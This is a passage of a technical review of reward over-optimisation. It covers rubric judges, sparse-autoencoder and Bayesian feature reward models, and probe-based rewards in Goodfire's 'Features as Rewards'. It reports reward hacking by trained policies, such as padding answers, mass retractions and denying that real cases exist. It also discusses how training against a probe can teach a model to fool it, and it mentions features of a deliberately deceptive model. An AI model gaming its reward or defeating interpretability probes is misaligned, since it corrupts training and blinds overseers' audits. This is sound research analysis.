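A policy can exploit credit that a judge grants wrongly, so the direction of the judge's errors matters as well as their number. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic judges, concludes that rubric judges mostly err by accepting too much. In tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, before any training, GPT-4o mini wrongly accepted 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria. This difference may help explain why Yang and colleagues' science run fared worse than their medical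 run.

The results of Xia and colleagues also suggest this. With GPT-4.1 mini as the training judge and no dropout, their 4B policy averaged 79.6% late in training on ResearchQA, the science benchmark, just below its peak of 80.0%. Yang and colleagues' 4B policy fell from a peak of 63.2% on the same benchmark to an average of 41.6%. The two experiments also differed in their training data and evaluation judges, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than directly swapping the training judge would be.

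### How much the rubric explains

A better judge did not make the policy's answers better overall. Mahmoud and colleagues showed judges pairs of medical answers, one from before training with the strong judge and one from after. When the judges had no rubric, they preferred the answer from before training on 78.4% of prompts. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% rewarded the absence of errors or other faults. The omission theorem describes this situation, in which a policy sacrifices whatever the reward leaves out.

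The list of qualities that Go and colleagues used applies to every prompt and includes relevance, repetition and excessive length. This should give some protection against the padding that rubrics encouraged, but the fitted weights make the protection weak. With GPT-3.5's ratings, the weight for not being too long is 0.016, so this quality has almost no influence on the reward, while the weight for the number of tokens is 0.101. A response that gains one standard deviation in length and loses one in its rating for not being too long therefore still gets a higher reward.

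A weighted sum also lets easy points make up for a serious failure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how an ordinary rubric reward changed. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. After training on this reward, the model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for the case.

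The researchers then kept every criterion word for word and changed only how the reward combined them. Training a 4B policy on the weighted sum raised its coverage of the detailed HealthBench criteria from 26.6% to 32.1%, but lowered its score on separate physician criteria for appropriate answers from 54.1% to 26.0%. The physician-criteria score was 34.9% when a response had to meet every criterion in a group to earn credit, and 36.7% when the judge read the whole list and gave a single score. Training with shorter answers gave 27.1%, so length alone doesn't explain the loss.

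Changing the sum therefore recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss, but left the policy well below its starting point. The same kind of reward also had different effects across subjects, lowering appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raising it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers did not establish why writing improved.

The compositional model is a weighted sum too. With GPT-3.5's weights, a gain of 0.8 standard deviations in detail fully offsets a loss of one standard deviation in factuality. Go and colleagues did not optimise their policy far enough to find out whether it would become more detailed but less factual.

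The judge's errors are the best-supported explanation for the decline in gold scores on rubric benchmarks, because changing only the judge nearly eliminated the decline. Qualities that the reward omits or underweights better explain why answers can get worse even with a good judge. The optimiser determines how fully a policy exploits either weakness.

Rubrics do not always do better than a standard reward model. Xia and colleagues trained the same policy on chat prompts with each kind of reward, using a standard reward model that already had extensive preference training. The late-training score was 77.1 with the standard model and 67.4 with the rubric. Go and colleagues found the opposite ranking with a much smaller dataset. The best result, 79.6, came from adding to the rubric score only the part of the standard model's score that the rubric did not predict.

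## Reward models built on sparse internal features

A developer who lists qualities by hand is likely to leave some out. A reward built on sparse internal features can draw on tens of thousands of properties. These reward models predict human preferences about as well as standard ones, and people can inspect and edit them more easily. There is less evidence that they resist over-optimisation, because most of the experiments use them only to choose among finished outputs.

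### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder represents an activation, here a list of a few thousand numbers, using a few active features. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and the autoencoder learns many more features than the activation has numbers.

The encoder computes a strength for every feature and keeps only the $K$ largest. The decoder multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results:

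$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b)\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $b$ is a learned offset, $z$ contains the feature strengths and $\hat a$ is the reconstruction. Training minimises the squared difference between $a$ and $\hat a$. Since only $K$ features can be active at once, the autoencoder reconstructs activations best if each direction captures a pattern that recurs in the data.

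Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, the offset is zero, $K$ is 1 and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder measures strength along these same directions, the activation (3, 4) has strengths of 3, 4 and 5. The encoder keeps only the largest, 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which is (3, 4). The activation (3, 0.2) has strengths of 3, 0.2 and 1.96, so the encoder keeps the 3 and the decoder returns (3, 0), with a squared error of 0.04.

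Training gives the features no names, so researchers often have a language model name each one from the texts that activate it most strongly.

### One weight for each feature

Zhang and colleagues call their reward model SARM. They trained its sparse autoencoder on web text, using activations from halfway through the layers of a Llama 3 model. Many sparse autoencoders learn from every token, but theirs learned only from the last token of each sentence, to capture the meaning of a passage rather than single words. In the version based on a 3B model, the dictionary has 49,152 features, of which 144 can be active at once.

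The researchers then discarded the layers above the encoder and gave each feature a weight $w_i$. The reward for a response depends on the features active at its final token:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\,z_i(x,y)$$

They fitted the weights to about 80,000 comparisons while retraining the layers beneath the encoder, which stayed frozen.

In the finished model, a feature for calculations and programming has a weight of 0.000801, and a feature for harmful actions and advice has a weight of −0.000877. As a hypothetical example, response A activates the calculation feature at 1,000, while response B activates it at 2,000 but also activates the harmful-advice feature at 1,000. A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.73, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 52%. If a developer doubles the weight for harmful advice, B's score falls to −0.15 and A's chance rises to 72%. Responses that don't activate the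 harmful-advice feature keep the same score.

Zhang and colleagues took a feature closely associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety prompts and hardly changed for all other answers. But the other answers included both the rejected answers to safety prompts and the answers to all other prompts, pooled together, so a rise limited to unsafe answers would be hard to see.

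The largest SARM, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models rank good responses above bad ones. GPT-4.1 scored 72.3, and Skywork, a standard reward model with 7.5 billion parameters, scored 71.8. About two-thirds of SARM's net lead over Skywork comes from one of the benchmark's six categories, which covers questions with several equally good answers. SARM scored slightly lower than Skywork on factuality and safety. Two smaller versions of SARM scored 62.5 and 64.2.

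Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy against SARM, so its resistance to over-optimisation is untested. Its benchmark score is a poor substitute for that test, since Raychev and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy on fixed examples did not reliably predict the quality of a policy trained with it.

### Whether features keep their meaning

Training the reward model changes the layers that produce the activations, but the frozen encoder still measures the same directions. In the two-number example, suppose apologies originally produced the activation (3, 4). If training makes long answers produce (3, 4) instead, the encoder will still give the third feature a strength of 5, but the feature will now indicate length.

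Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o name the features only after this retraining, so the names describe the finished reward model. They did not compare these names with names from before retraining, which would have shown how many features had changed. Another of their tests suggests that retraining can adapt to almost any set of directions. When they replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the benchmark score fell by 5.2 points to 68.4. The original features therefore help, but a reward model can do fairly well with directions that initially meant nothing.

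Some direct evidence indicates that retraining can change what a feature is associated with. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied a public sparse autoencoder to a model that Anthropic had trained to be deceptive. Forty-three features distinguished responses that concealed something from responses that confessed. A comparison with the base model indicated that the deceptive training had created some of these associations and strengthened others.

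The feature names can also be imprecise. In SARM, a sentence about code reusability appears among the examples for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". The feature for ethical considerations activates on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The published version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues shows a profanity feature that activates on both a description of a foul-mouthed robot and "I made a decision to stop cussing." A negative weight on this feature would penalise both, and a policy could learn to avoid the subject of swearing altogether.

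### Non-negative factors with uncertainty

SARM takes its features from an autoencoder that knew nothing about preferences. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, learn the features from the comparisons themselves. They replace a reward model's last layer with 1,024 factors. Each response has its own strength $\theta_k$ for every factor, while the weights $\Phi_k$ are the same for all responses. None of these numbers can be negative:

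$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{1024}\theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k\ge 0,\quad \Phi_k\ge 0$$

The method encourages sparse strengths, so that few factors account for any one response, and sparse weights, so that the reward ignores many factors. On RewardBench, an earlier benchmark of the same type, Duan and colleagues found that in 25.5% of pairs the weights corrected factors that pointed to the wrong response.

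The model is Bayesian because it learns a probability distribution for each strength and weight instead of a single value. During training it draws random values from these distributions. A penalty keeps the distributions close to a prior that makes small values the most likely.

Uncertainty makes the predicted preferences less extreme. If one response scores exactly 2 points higher than the other, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it an 88% chance of being preferred. If the difference is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the chance is the average of 50% and 98%, or 74%. This should keep the model from learning large score differences from inconsistent labels. But the reward formula doesn't lower the reward when uncertainty is high, unlike the cautious ensemble rules that Coste and colleagues tested.

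Duan and colleagues compared their model with several alternatives, including GRM, InfoRM and an ensemble of three reward models. GRM continues to train the model to write text while it learns to score responses. InfoRM compresses the activations to discard information irrelevant to preferences. The table gives percentage accuracy for reward models based on Gemma 2B and trained on 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons. For GRM, it shows the best of three versions in each column.

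| Reward model | Held-out data, 40,000 | RewardBench, 40,000 | Held-out data, 400,000 | RewardBench, 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.8 | 64.5 | 72.1 | 68.2 |
| Ensemble of three | 69.9 | 65.2 | 72.8 | 67.0 |
| GRM | 71.5 | 70.8 | 73.9 | 70.8 |
| InfoRM | 71.6 | 71.2 | 76.2 | 72.7 |
| Bayesian non-negative | 74.2 | 72.5 | 77.0 | 73.2 |

The feature-based model has a large advantage over the standard model, but only a small one over InfoRM when there is more data. With a newer base model, Gemma 2 2B, and 400,000 comparisons, InfoRM scored higher on RewardBench, 80.7% against 79.5%. The feature-based model also performed well despite errors in the labels. With a quarter of the 40,000 labels flipped, its accuracy on held-out data was 71.8%, compared with 66.0% for the standard model.

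The cause of these gains is less clear. The new model's learning rate was five times that of the baselines, which could explain part of the difference. The prior probably explains little of it, because the penalty's coefficient is only 0.00001. At a tenth of that value, overall results were the worst of any setting tried, but accuracy on RewardBench was still 72.7%.

### Over-optimisation curves and trained policies

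To test for over-optimisation, Duan and colleagues used best-of-n sampling with up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 5. A 7B reward model served as the gold judge. Every proxy reward rose with $n$, and the standard model's rose the most. With Gemma 2 2B, the responses selected by the standard model had the lowest gold scores, and those selected by the Bayesian model had the highest. The standard model showed over-optimisation as $n$ grew, while the Bayesian model's selections remained consistent with the gold reward.

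This resembles what Go and colleagues found with named qualities, and it has similar limits. Gao and colleagues went as far as 60,000 responses, so a later peak could lie outside the range tested. The gold judge was also trained on Unified-Feedback, the collection of comparisons that supplied the proxies' training data. If that collection favours long answers, for instance, the judge and the proxies may share the bias, and the curves would not reveal it.

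A separate test of length used pairs in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and reward was 0.488 for the standard model and 0.123 for the Bayesian one, but accuracy on these pairs rose only from 33.6% to about 36%, still below the 50% that guessing would give.

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Duan and colleagues trained policies against their reward. They used PPO on two 8B models with 20,000 prompts and tested the resulting policies on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following. The paper reports average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points, but its averages for the starting models don't match the individual scores. Averaging those scores gives an improvement from 67.5 to 75.0 for the first policy and from 62.1 to 62.3 for the second.

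Nearly all of the first policy's gain comes from two benchmarks. Its trivia score rose from 32.6 to 72.0, and its reading comprehension score rose from 66.5 to 83.3. The trivia gain is more likely to reflect a change in how the policy answers than new knowledge. For the second policy, four of the five other rewards tested led to a higher average.

Two experts also compared 50 pairs of answers from the first policy and its starting model. On average, they chose the trained policy 51% of the time and the starting model 31% of the time, and the rest were ties. GPT-4.1's judgments were similar. These results show that the reward can improve a policy, but they compare only the start and end of training, so they don't rule out an earlier peak in quality.

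### What a sum of non-negative terms can express

A reward built without negative numbers can still penalise faults, because only differences between scores matter. Suppose an ideal reward is $d - f$, where $d$ measures useful detail and $f$ is 1 if the response contains a falsehood and 0 otherwise. The non-negative sum $d + (1-f)$ ranks all responses in the same way, but it gives a point to responses without falsehoods instead of subtracting one from responses that contain them.

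In defence of their model, Duan and colleagues point out that the sum can also handle qualities that matter only in combination. If detail matters only when it is accurate, the layers below the sum can compute a single factor for accurate detail.

In the Bayesian model, a factor that detects a fault can never lower the score, whereas SARM's harmful-advice feature has a negative weight. The lowest weight the Bayesian model can give such a factor is zero, so it can penalise the fault only through another factor that adds to the score whenever the fault is absent. Most responses contain no dangerous advice, so a factor for its absence would have to be active almost all the time. That fits poorly with a model designed to keep most factors inactive.

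Factor 343 can reward bad responses. It is among the 20 factors with the highest weights, so it can substantially raise a response's score. Its strongest example is the question "How do I blow up a balloon?" with the reply "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." According to GPT-5, which the researchers used to interpret the factors, it also activates on explicit harmful instructions. The factor therefore seems to represent the subject of safety rather than safe conduct. The reward adds points in both cases, so other factors have to separate a good refusal from a bad one.

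Duan and colleagues retrained the model to see whether it would find similar factors, and the same mixture appeared. In one new run, they list factor 823 under both safety refusals and compliance with unsafe requests. Some groups of factors recurred in most runs, but others were missing from one or two. Giving a factor a name and a positive weight does not guarantee that a policy can safely produce more of it.

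### Correcting features linked to wrongly high scores

Features can also be used to repair an existing reward model. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song et al., 2025) examines process reward models, which score each step of a solution. In one of its examples, a step scored 0.973 despite stating that $x$ is at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible. The researchers attribute this to training labels that favoured certain phrases and styles whether or not the mathematics was right.

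One method trains a sparse autoencoder on every layer of a reward model and labels steps that are wrong but score highly. It then compares each feature's average strength on those steps with its average on all other steps. A feature counts as suspicious if the difference is more than four times its standard error.

The correction asks what score a step would get if the suspicious feature had other values. The researchers set the feature to each of a range of values $v$, pass the edited activation through the rest of the reward model, and average the resulting scores according to how common each value is in the data:

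$$\hat R(x)=\sum_{v} R(x,\,Z=v)\,P(Z=v)$$

Here $Z$ is the feature's strength. Suppose a certain phrase activates the feature in 20% of steps. A wrong step that contains the phrase scores 0.90, and would score 0.50 without the feature. A correct step without the phrase scores 0.70, and would score 0.95 with the feature. Before correction, the wrong step scores higher. After correction, the wrong step scores 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.58 and the correct step scores 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.75.

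Song and colleagues tested this with beam search, which repeatedly generates possible next steps and keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions, in this case four. Averaged across two reward models and three language models, accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, which contains competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K, which contains school word problems. Accuracy improved in all 12 combinations of reward model, language model and dataset. Editing the suspicious features lowered the scores of wrong but highly scored steps by about 0.04 on average and barely changed the scores of other steps. Editing random features had little effect on either group.

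The edits show that the chosen features influence the reward model's scores, but not that those features are irrelevant to correctness, as the method assumes. For example, a feature could be associated with wrongly high scores because it marks difficult problems, and the correction would then discard useful information. The consistent gains suggest that the correction removed more error than useful information in these tests. However, the language models never trained on the corrected reward, and a policy trained on it could learn to exploit features that the researchers had not corrected.

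### Features that accompany success and features that cause it

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) describes an experiment in which a reward from sparse features rose without any benefit. The experiment used Octo-Base, a model that controls a robot arm, in a simulator. Robots usually receive a success signal only at the end of a task, so a signal from internal features at every step would be useful. The features looked promising because they varied with the task and its stages, and in a small pilot they were associated with success.

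The researchers sampled several short action sequences at a time and had the robot carry out the one with the highest feature reward. This produced much higher rewards than choosing at random, but the robot completed the task no more often. They used four starting conditions in which the unmodified model always completed the task. Their sampling procedure, without any selection by reward, succeeded in three of the four. Selecting by feature reward, selecting at random and selecting by randomly chosen features each succeeded in one.

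With only four trials, a gap of at least three successes to one in the sampler's favour would occur about a quarter of the time even if the sampler and the feature reward were equally reliable. The result does show that a large rise in a feature reward can come with no visible improvement in the task. It doesn't show that the feature reward itself did harm, because random selection did just as badly.

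A feature can predict success without causing it. Suppose a robot succeeds in half of its attempts, and a feature is active in 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures. When the feature is active, the chance of success is 80%. If the feature represents a firm grip, actions that activate it should make success more likely. If it instead represents the arm pulling back once the job is done, the robot can pull its arm back without doing the job, and its success rate will stay at 50% or fall. The data collected before optimisation look the same in both cases. The arm feature may still be useful for monitoring, as long as nobody optimises it.

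Researchers often study features through correlations alone, a criticism Bal (2026) makes of sparse autoencoder evaluation in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, similarly point out that existing methods show which features activate but not which ones change a model's output when amplified. Their method trains a policy to choose which features to amplify, and so identifies those that change the output.

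A feature that affects behaviour is not necessarily a good reward. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues changed how robots acted by amplifying features in models that turn images and instructions into actions. But a feature that controls an arm's movement could be a bad reward, because more of that movement may not help with the task. The decisive test is to optimise the feature and measure task success separately.

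*Mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for RL*, a LessWrong post, describes a small experiment that trained a language model for 100 steps of GRPO on 500 GSM8K questions. With a reward for correct answers alone, the model solved 74 of 100 new questions. With a reward that used sparse features, it solved 76, a difference that could easily be chance. A third run used a reward based on a single direction in the activations, whose strength correlated with correctness at about 0.5. Its accuracy was 11 points lower than with sparse features, and also lower than with the reward for correct answers alone. The post attributes this to other properties mixed into the direction, such as difficulty, length and style, which training amplified along with correctness.

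## Probes on a frozen model as the reward

A much larger experiment gives the best evidence so far that a model's activations can supply a useful training reward. In *Features as Rewards*, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to correct its own false claims. Most of the reward came from probes that read the activations of a frozen copy of the model. When the probes also helped to select and place corrections at test time, false claims fell by 58%.

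The researchers chose factual errors because checking for them takes a lot of work. Someone has to look up each claim, and a long answer contains dozens. Earlier research had found that a model's activations often carry information about whether a claim is false, even when the claim is worded confidently.

### From a false claim to a correction

To get labels for training the probes, the researchers had Gemma write four long answers to each of about 21,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, extracted about five million checkable claims from the answers and looked each one up on the web twice. It found support for 65% and none for 23%. The rest were unclear, often because the two checks disagreed. Gemma then tried to correct or retract the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the attempts. Only 14.7% of the corrections fixed the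 error, but 69.4% of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

The researchers used these labels to train four probes on Gemma's activations. A localisation probe marks where each claim begins and ends, and a classification probe estimates the chance that it is false. A correction probe and a retraction probe estimate the chance that an attempted repair succeeded.

One published answer calls the baseball player Babe Ruth a "12-time World Series champion" who won some of the titles as a coach. The localisation probe marked this claim, and the classification probe gave it at least a 70% chance of being false, the threshold for action. A separate prompt then presented the claim to the policy as a possible error in a student's work, with the options to maintain, correct or retract it. The policy corrected it, writing that Ruth won seven titles, all as a player. Gemini graded the error as fixed.

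In training, the policy writes 32 attempts for each flagged claim. The frozen copy of Gemma processes them, and the correction or retraction probe scores them. Attempts whose rewards are above the group's average become more probable. The reward applies only to the attempts, not to the answer that contained the claim.

At test time, the probes can be used to choose among 32 attempts. The most common action among them is selected, and the highest-scoring attempt that takes that action is inserted into the answer directly after the false claim. The policy then continues writing from there.

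### What the reward includes and omits

The probes estimate only whether an attempt resolved the error, so the researchers multiplied their score by two other checks:

$$R = \text{legibility}\times\text{substance}\times p$$

Here $p$ is the score from the correction or retraction probe. The other two judgements are each 0 or 1 and come from the frozen Gemma's answers to written questions. An attempt that fails either check gets a reward of 0 however high its probe score, unlike with the weighted sums used for rubrics. In practice, the researchers gave −0.2 to attempts that were illegible, badly formatted or too long.

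Each check guards against something the probes could miss. Without the legibility check, the policy could earn reward for garbled text that produced the right activations. The substance check requires an attempt to identify what was wrong, so a vague remark that something may be mistaken earns nothing. Attempts that mention "the student" or "the grader" also earn nothing, because they would make no sense inside an answer. A stricter check caps a correction's reward at 0.65 if it replaces a specific claim with a less specific one. The researchers also limited probe scores to between 0.1 and 0.95 to reduce noise, which removes any benefit from pushing a score beyond those limits.

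A policy could still satisfy all these checks by retracting everything, since admitting doubt is easier than supplying the right fact. The researchers therefore aimed for 60% corrections and 40% retractions. They multiplied the reward for retractions by 0.65 and subtracted an offset $\lambda$ from the retraction probe's score. After each step, they changed $\lambda$ by 0.2 times the difference between the actual share of retractions and 40%.

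Suppose a correction has a probe score of 0.5 and a retraction of the same claim has one of 0.9. With $\lambda = 0$, the retraction receives a reward of 0.65 × 0.9, or 0.585, so training favours it. If 60% of attempts are retractions, $\lambda$ rises by 0.04 per step. After four steps, the retraction receives 0.65 × 0.74, or 0.481, and training favours the correction.

The table shows the policy's results over the course of training, without best-of-32 selection. The first three columns of results show what happened to the false claims that the probes flagged. The last shows how often the policy maintained a true claim that the probes had flagged by mistake. All figures are percentages, averaged over three random seeds.

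| Training step | Fixed | Correctly retracted | Total resolved | True claims maintained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 12.9 | 17.1 | 37.1 |
| 60 | 2.6 | 50.3 | 52.9 | 5.4 |
| 96 | 9.9 | 20.9 | 30.8 | 0.3 |
| 240 | 13.9 | 38.8 | 52.7 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 13.5 | 42.8 | 56.3 | 0.1 |
| 360 | 16.5 | 35.7 | 52.2 | 0.1 |

By step 60, the policy was retracting half of the false claims, which was easier than correcting them, and it corrected fewer than it had before training. At step 96, it made more corrections and far fewer retractions, with a lower total, as one would expect once the handicap took effect.

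The reward gives no credit for maintaining a claim, even a true one, and the researchers did not guard against this omission. The last column shows that the policy almost completely stopped maintaining claims, as expected from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. In one answer to a legal question, the policy interrupted an evidently invented example about a sculptor to object that no such sculptor was known. The damage is limited because about 85% of the claims that the probes flag are false. With less accurate probes, the same behaviour would spoil many more true claims.

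### Why the scorer is a frozen copy

If the probes had read the policy's own activations, the policy could have raised its score either by changing what it writes or by changing how it represents the same words internally. Suppose the policy wrongly writes that Ruth won nine titles, and the correction probe scores this sentence at 0.2. Training might change the policy's weights so that the same sentence produces activations like those of a true correction, which could raise the score to 0.9. A probe on the frozen copy would still score the sentence at 0.2, because the copy's weights never change.

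The gradient of the average reward makes the difference exact. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $r_\theta(y)$ for the score of text $y$,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y)\big]$$

The first term of the gradient makes high-scoring texts more probable, while the second raises the scores of texts without changing the texts themselves. With a frozen scorer, the score does not depend on $\theta$, so the second term is zero. If developers instead backpropagate through a probe on the policy's own activations, training also follows the second term, which directly trains the policy to defeat the probe. An intermediate option is to have the probe read the policy's activations but treat the score as an ordinary reward. The update then ignores the second term, although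 a given text's score can still change as the weights change.

Scoring with a frozen copy prevents the policy from earning reward through hidden changes in its own activations, but the policy can still find sentences that the copy misjudges. This kind of over-optimisation can happen with any reward model, which is also normally a separate model with fixed weights. In a discussion of *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant points out that a standard reward model is essentially a probe on a language model's last layer.

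*Features as Rewards* suggests that simple probes should resist over-optimisation better than a full reward model, because a probe has far fewer trained weights and can use only features Gemma already has. Go and colleagues argued similarly for their 14 weights. But larger reward models did better in Gao and colleagues' experiment, so any advantage would have to come from combining relatively few trained weights with the knowledge of a 12B model.

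### Where the 58% comes from

The headline figure describes a system in which probes monitor the policy and insert its corrections while it writes. The policy on its own improved much less. Gemini counted the false claims in answers to 999 questions held out from training:

| | False claims per answer | Reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy alone | 15.8 | 10 |
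| With corrections inserted during writing | 9.6 | 35 |
| After counting what the corrections resolve | 7.4 | 13 |

The first 10 points are a side benefit, because training rewarded the policy for repairing claims, not for making fewer false ones. The next 35 come from how inserted corrections affect the rest of the answer. An early correction can stop later claims from building on the same mistake, and the researchers suggest it also makes the model more careful in general.

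The last 13 points come from the claims that the corrections address. The probes catch 56% of the 9.6 false claims remaining per answer, or about 5.4. The policy fixes 22% of these and correctly retracts 36%, which resolves about 3.1. It also wrongly corrects or retracts about 0.9 true claims, so the net gain is 2.2. Resolved false claims stay in the text, followed by the correction or retraction, and a retraction doesn't give the reader the right answer.

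Much of the reduction does not require reinforcement learning. When the researchers gave the original Gemma the same monitoring and inserted its own corrections, false claims fell by about 31%, even though those corrections resolved only about a fifth of the errors the probes caught. The trained policy cuts false claims by about 57% without best-of-32 selection, so training accounts for roughly 25 of the 58 points.

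Probe scores were also better than Gemma's own written ratings for choosing among attempts. The researchers had the original Gemma write up to 256 attempts per claim, then selected among them either by probe score or by Gemma's rating from 1 to 10. A single attempt resolved 17% of caught errors, compared with 34% when selecting by probe score and 22% when selecting by written rating. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers trained a policy on such ratings, and it made more false claims than before. They attribute this to the rating model's poor ability to tell good attempts from bad ones.

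Scoring with the probes cost about 90 times less than scoring with Gemini would have. Gemini would have needed 9.8 million searches to score 32,768 attempts at each of 300 steps, which would cost $344,064 at $35 per thousand searches. The probes' scoring over the same steps took 12.4 hours on 128 processors and cost about $3,818. This comparison excludes the roughly 660,000 attempts that Gemini graded to train the two reward probes. At the same price per search, that grading would add about $23,000 and reduce the saving on a first run to a factor of about 13, though later runs could reuse the probes. The estimate also ignores the possibility that Gemini's more accurate rewards would have trained the policy in fewer steps.

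### Checks for side effects

The trained policy made almost as many claims per answer as the original Gemma (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it did not reduce its errors by making fewer claims. With inserted corrections, the number fell to 59.1, but that explains little of the improvement. At Gemma's original error rate, 59.1 claims would include about 16.3 false ones, and Gemini found 9.6.

In a blind test, Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers for completeness, clarity, specificity and accuracy. It chose the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time, and with that many pairs, a result between about 47% and 53% is consistent with no preference. The researchers take this as evidence that the style of the answers did not get worse. But the trained policy's answers contained 10% fewer false claims, and the test did not detect that improvement, so it could also have missed a decline of similar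 size.

The test also left out the inserted corrections. The full system interrupts each answer about six times, usually with a phrase such as "actually, let me check that". People might find this irritating even if they value the accuracy. The interruptions seriously damaged about 3% of answers. In an answer about a real US Supreme Court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the policy first made a valid correction but later wrote that it did not know the case. For the rest of the answer, it kept discussing the case and then retracting what it had just written.

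Scores on ten standard benchmarks hardly changed. The largest difference was on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. MMLU has thousands of questions, so this small loss is probably real. The result on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, is less informative. The original Gemma scored 23.3 in the researchers' set-up, against a published 83.8, so the test probably didn't measure most of the model's mathematical ability.

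In long answers, the trained policy's average KL divergence from the original model was about 0.019 per token on unsupported claims and 0.015 on supported ones. The direction is encouraging, because the policy should change most where it was wrong, but the difference is smaller than the variation in the measurements.

The probes still worked when they read the trained policy's activations. With best-of-32 selection, the policy fixed 22.9% of caught errors when the probes read its own activations and 22.7% when they read the frozen copy's. Rates of correct retraction were also almost equal, at 32.4% and 32.7%. The monitoring probes caught 61% of the trained policy's false claims, compared with 62% of the original model's. A developer can therefore run the system without keeping a second 12B model in memory. These results do not establish what a new probe fitted to the trained model would detect.

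### Whether the reward was over-optimised

The experiment shows that a policy can improve substantially under a reward from probes. Training covered 360 steps and about 11.8 million attempted repairs, and Gemini's grades confirm that the attempts became much better. That makes it a stronger test than the one by Go and colleagues, which selected among finished responses.

The researchers did not look for the point at which quality starts to fall. The share of errors fixed was still rising when they stopped training. The total resolved was four points lower at step 360 than at step 300, but this need not be over-optimisation, because retractions fell while corrections rose, which the 60:40 target encourages. The researchers could test whether the probes' scores become misleading by training for several times as long and comparing the scores with Gemini's grades throughout. They consider it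 plausible that further optimisation would teach the policy to evade the probes.

A KL penalty limited the optimisation, but the researchers replaced its reference model with the current policy every 192 steps. The penalty therefore limited how far the policy could move between replacements, but not how far it could move in total from the original Gemma.

Some of the randomly chosen examples show behaviours that longer training might exaggerate. The trained policy often denies that something exists, which is usually safe because most flagged claims are false. But it also denied the existence of two real Supreme Court cases, a well-known reinforcement learning algorithm and a nineteenth-century instrument maker. Other corrections replace an invented citation with a general statement about what many studies have found. These statements are accurate and Gemini accepted them as fixes, but they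 are much easier to get right than specific facts.

A further limitation is that Gemini both labelled the data that trained the probes and judged the finished policy. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the evaluation would miss errors that the proxy and its judge share. If Gemini tends to accept plausible but wrong corrections, the probes will learn to accept them, the policy will learn to write them, and Gemini will count them as successes. Web search should make such errors less common, and the researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, but a different grader would still have made the 58% more convincing.

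### The objection to training on interpretability signals

Many AI safety researchers object to using probes as the reward, however well it reduces errors. They hope to use interpretability to audit models, for example to detect lying or aims that a model's behaviour does not reveal. Such an audit is informative only if training has not taught the model to pass it. Some therefore call training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique".

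Critics in the discussion of *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argue that if developers train against a detector and the bad behaviour disappears, the behaviour may be gone, or the model's activations may just no longer reveal it. Only a detector that was not used in training could distinguish the two. One critic also expects AI companies to adopt any such method that seems to work, and to assume it is harmless until someone proves otherwise.

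Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay outlining the company's research programme, agrees that naive versions, which backpropagate through a probe, teach a model to fool the probe. But it says that simple changes, such as running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, have so far held up through billions of tokens of training. Its general principle is to avoid working against what training teaches. A model will find a way around an obstacle to something it has to learn, but is under less pressure to do so when an acceptable alternative is easy to learn.

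Goodfire proposes training with one set of interpretability techniques and auditing with another. Training uses its tools millions of times, so they must take little compute. An audit happens once before release, so it can use slower and more thorough methods, such as AI agents that investigate a model's internals. Goodfire concedes that tools built on the same assumptions could all fail together, and that nobody should use the approach to train a leading model before testing it extensively.

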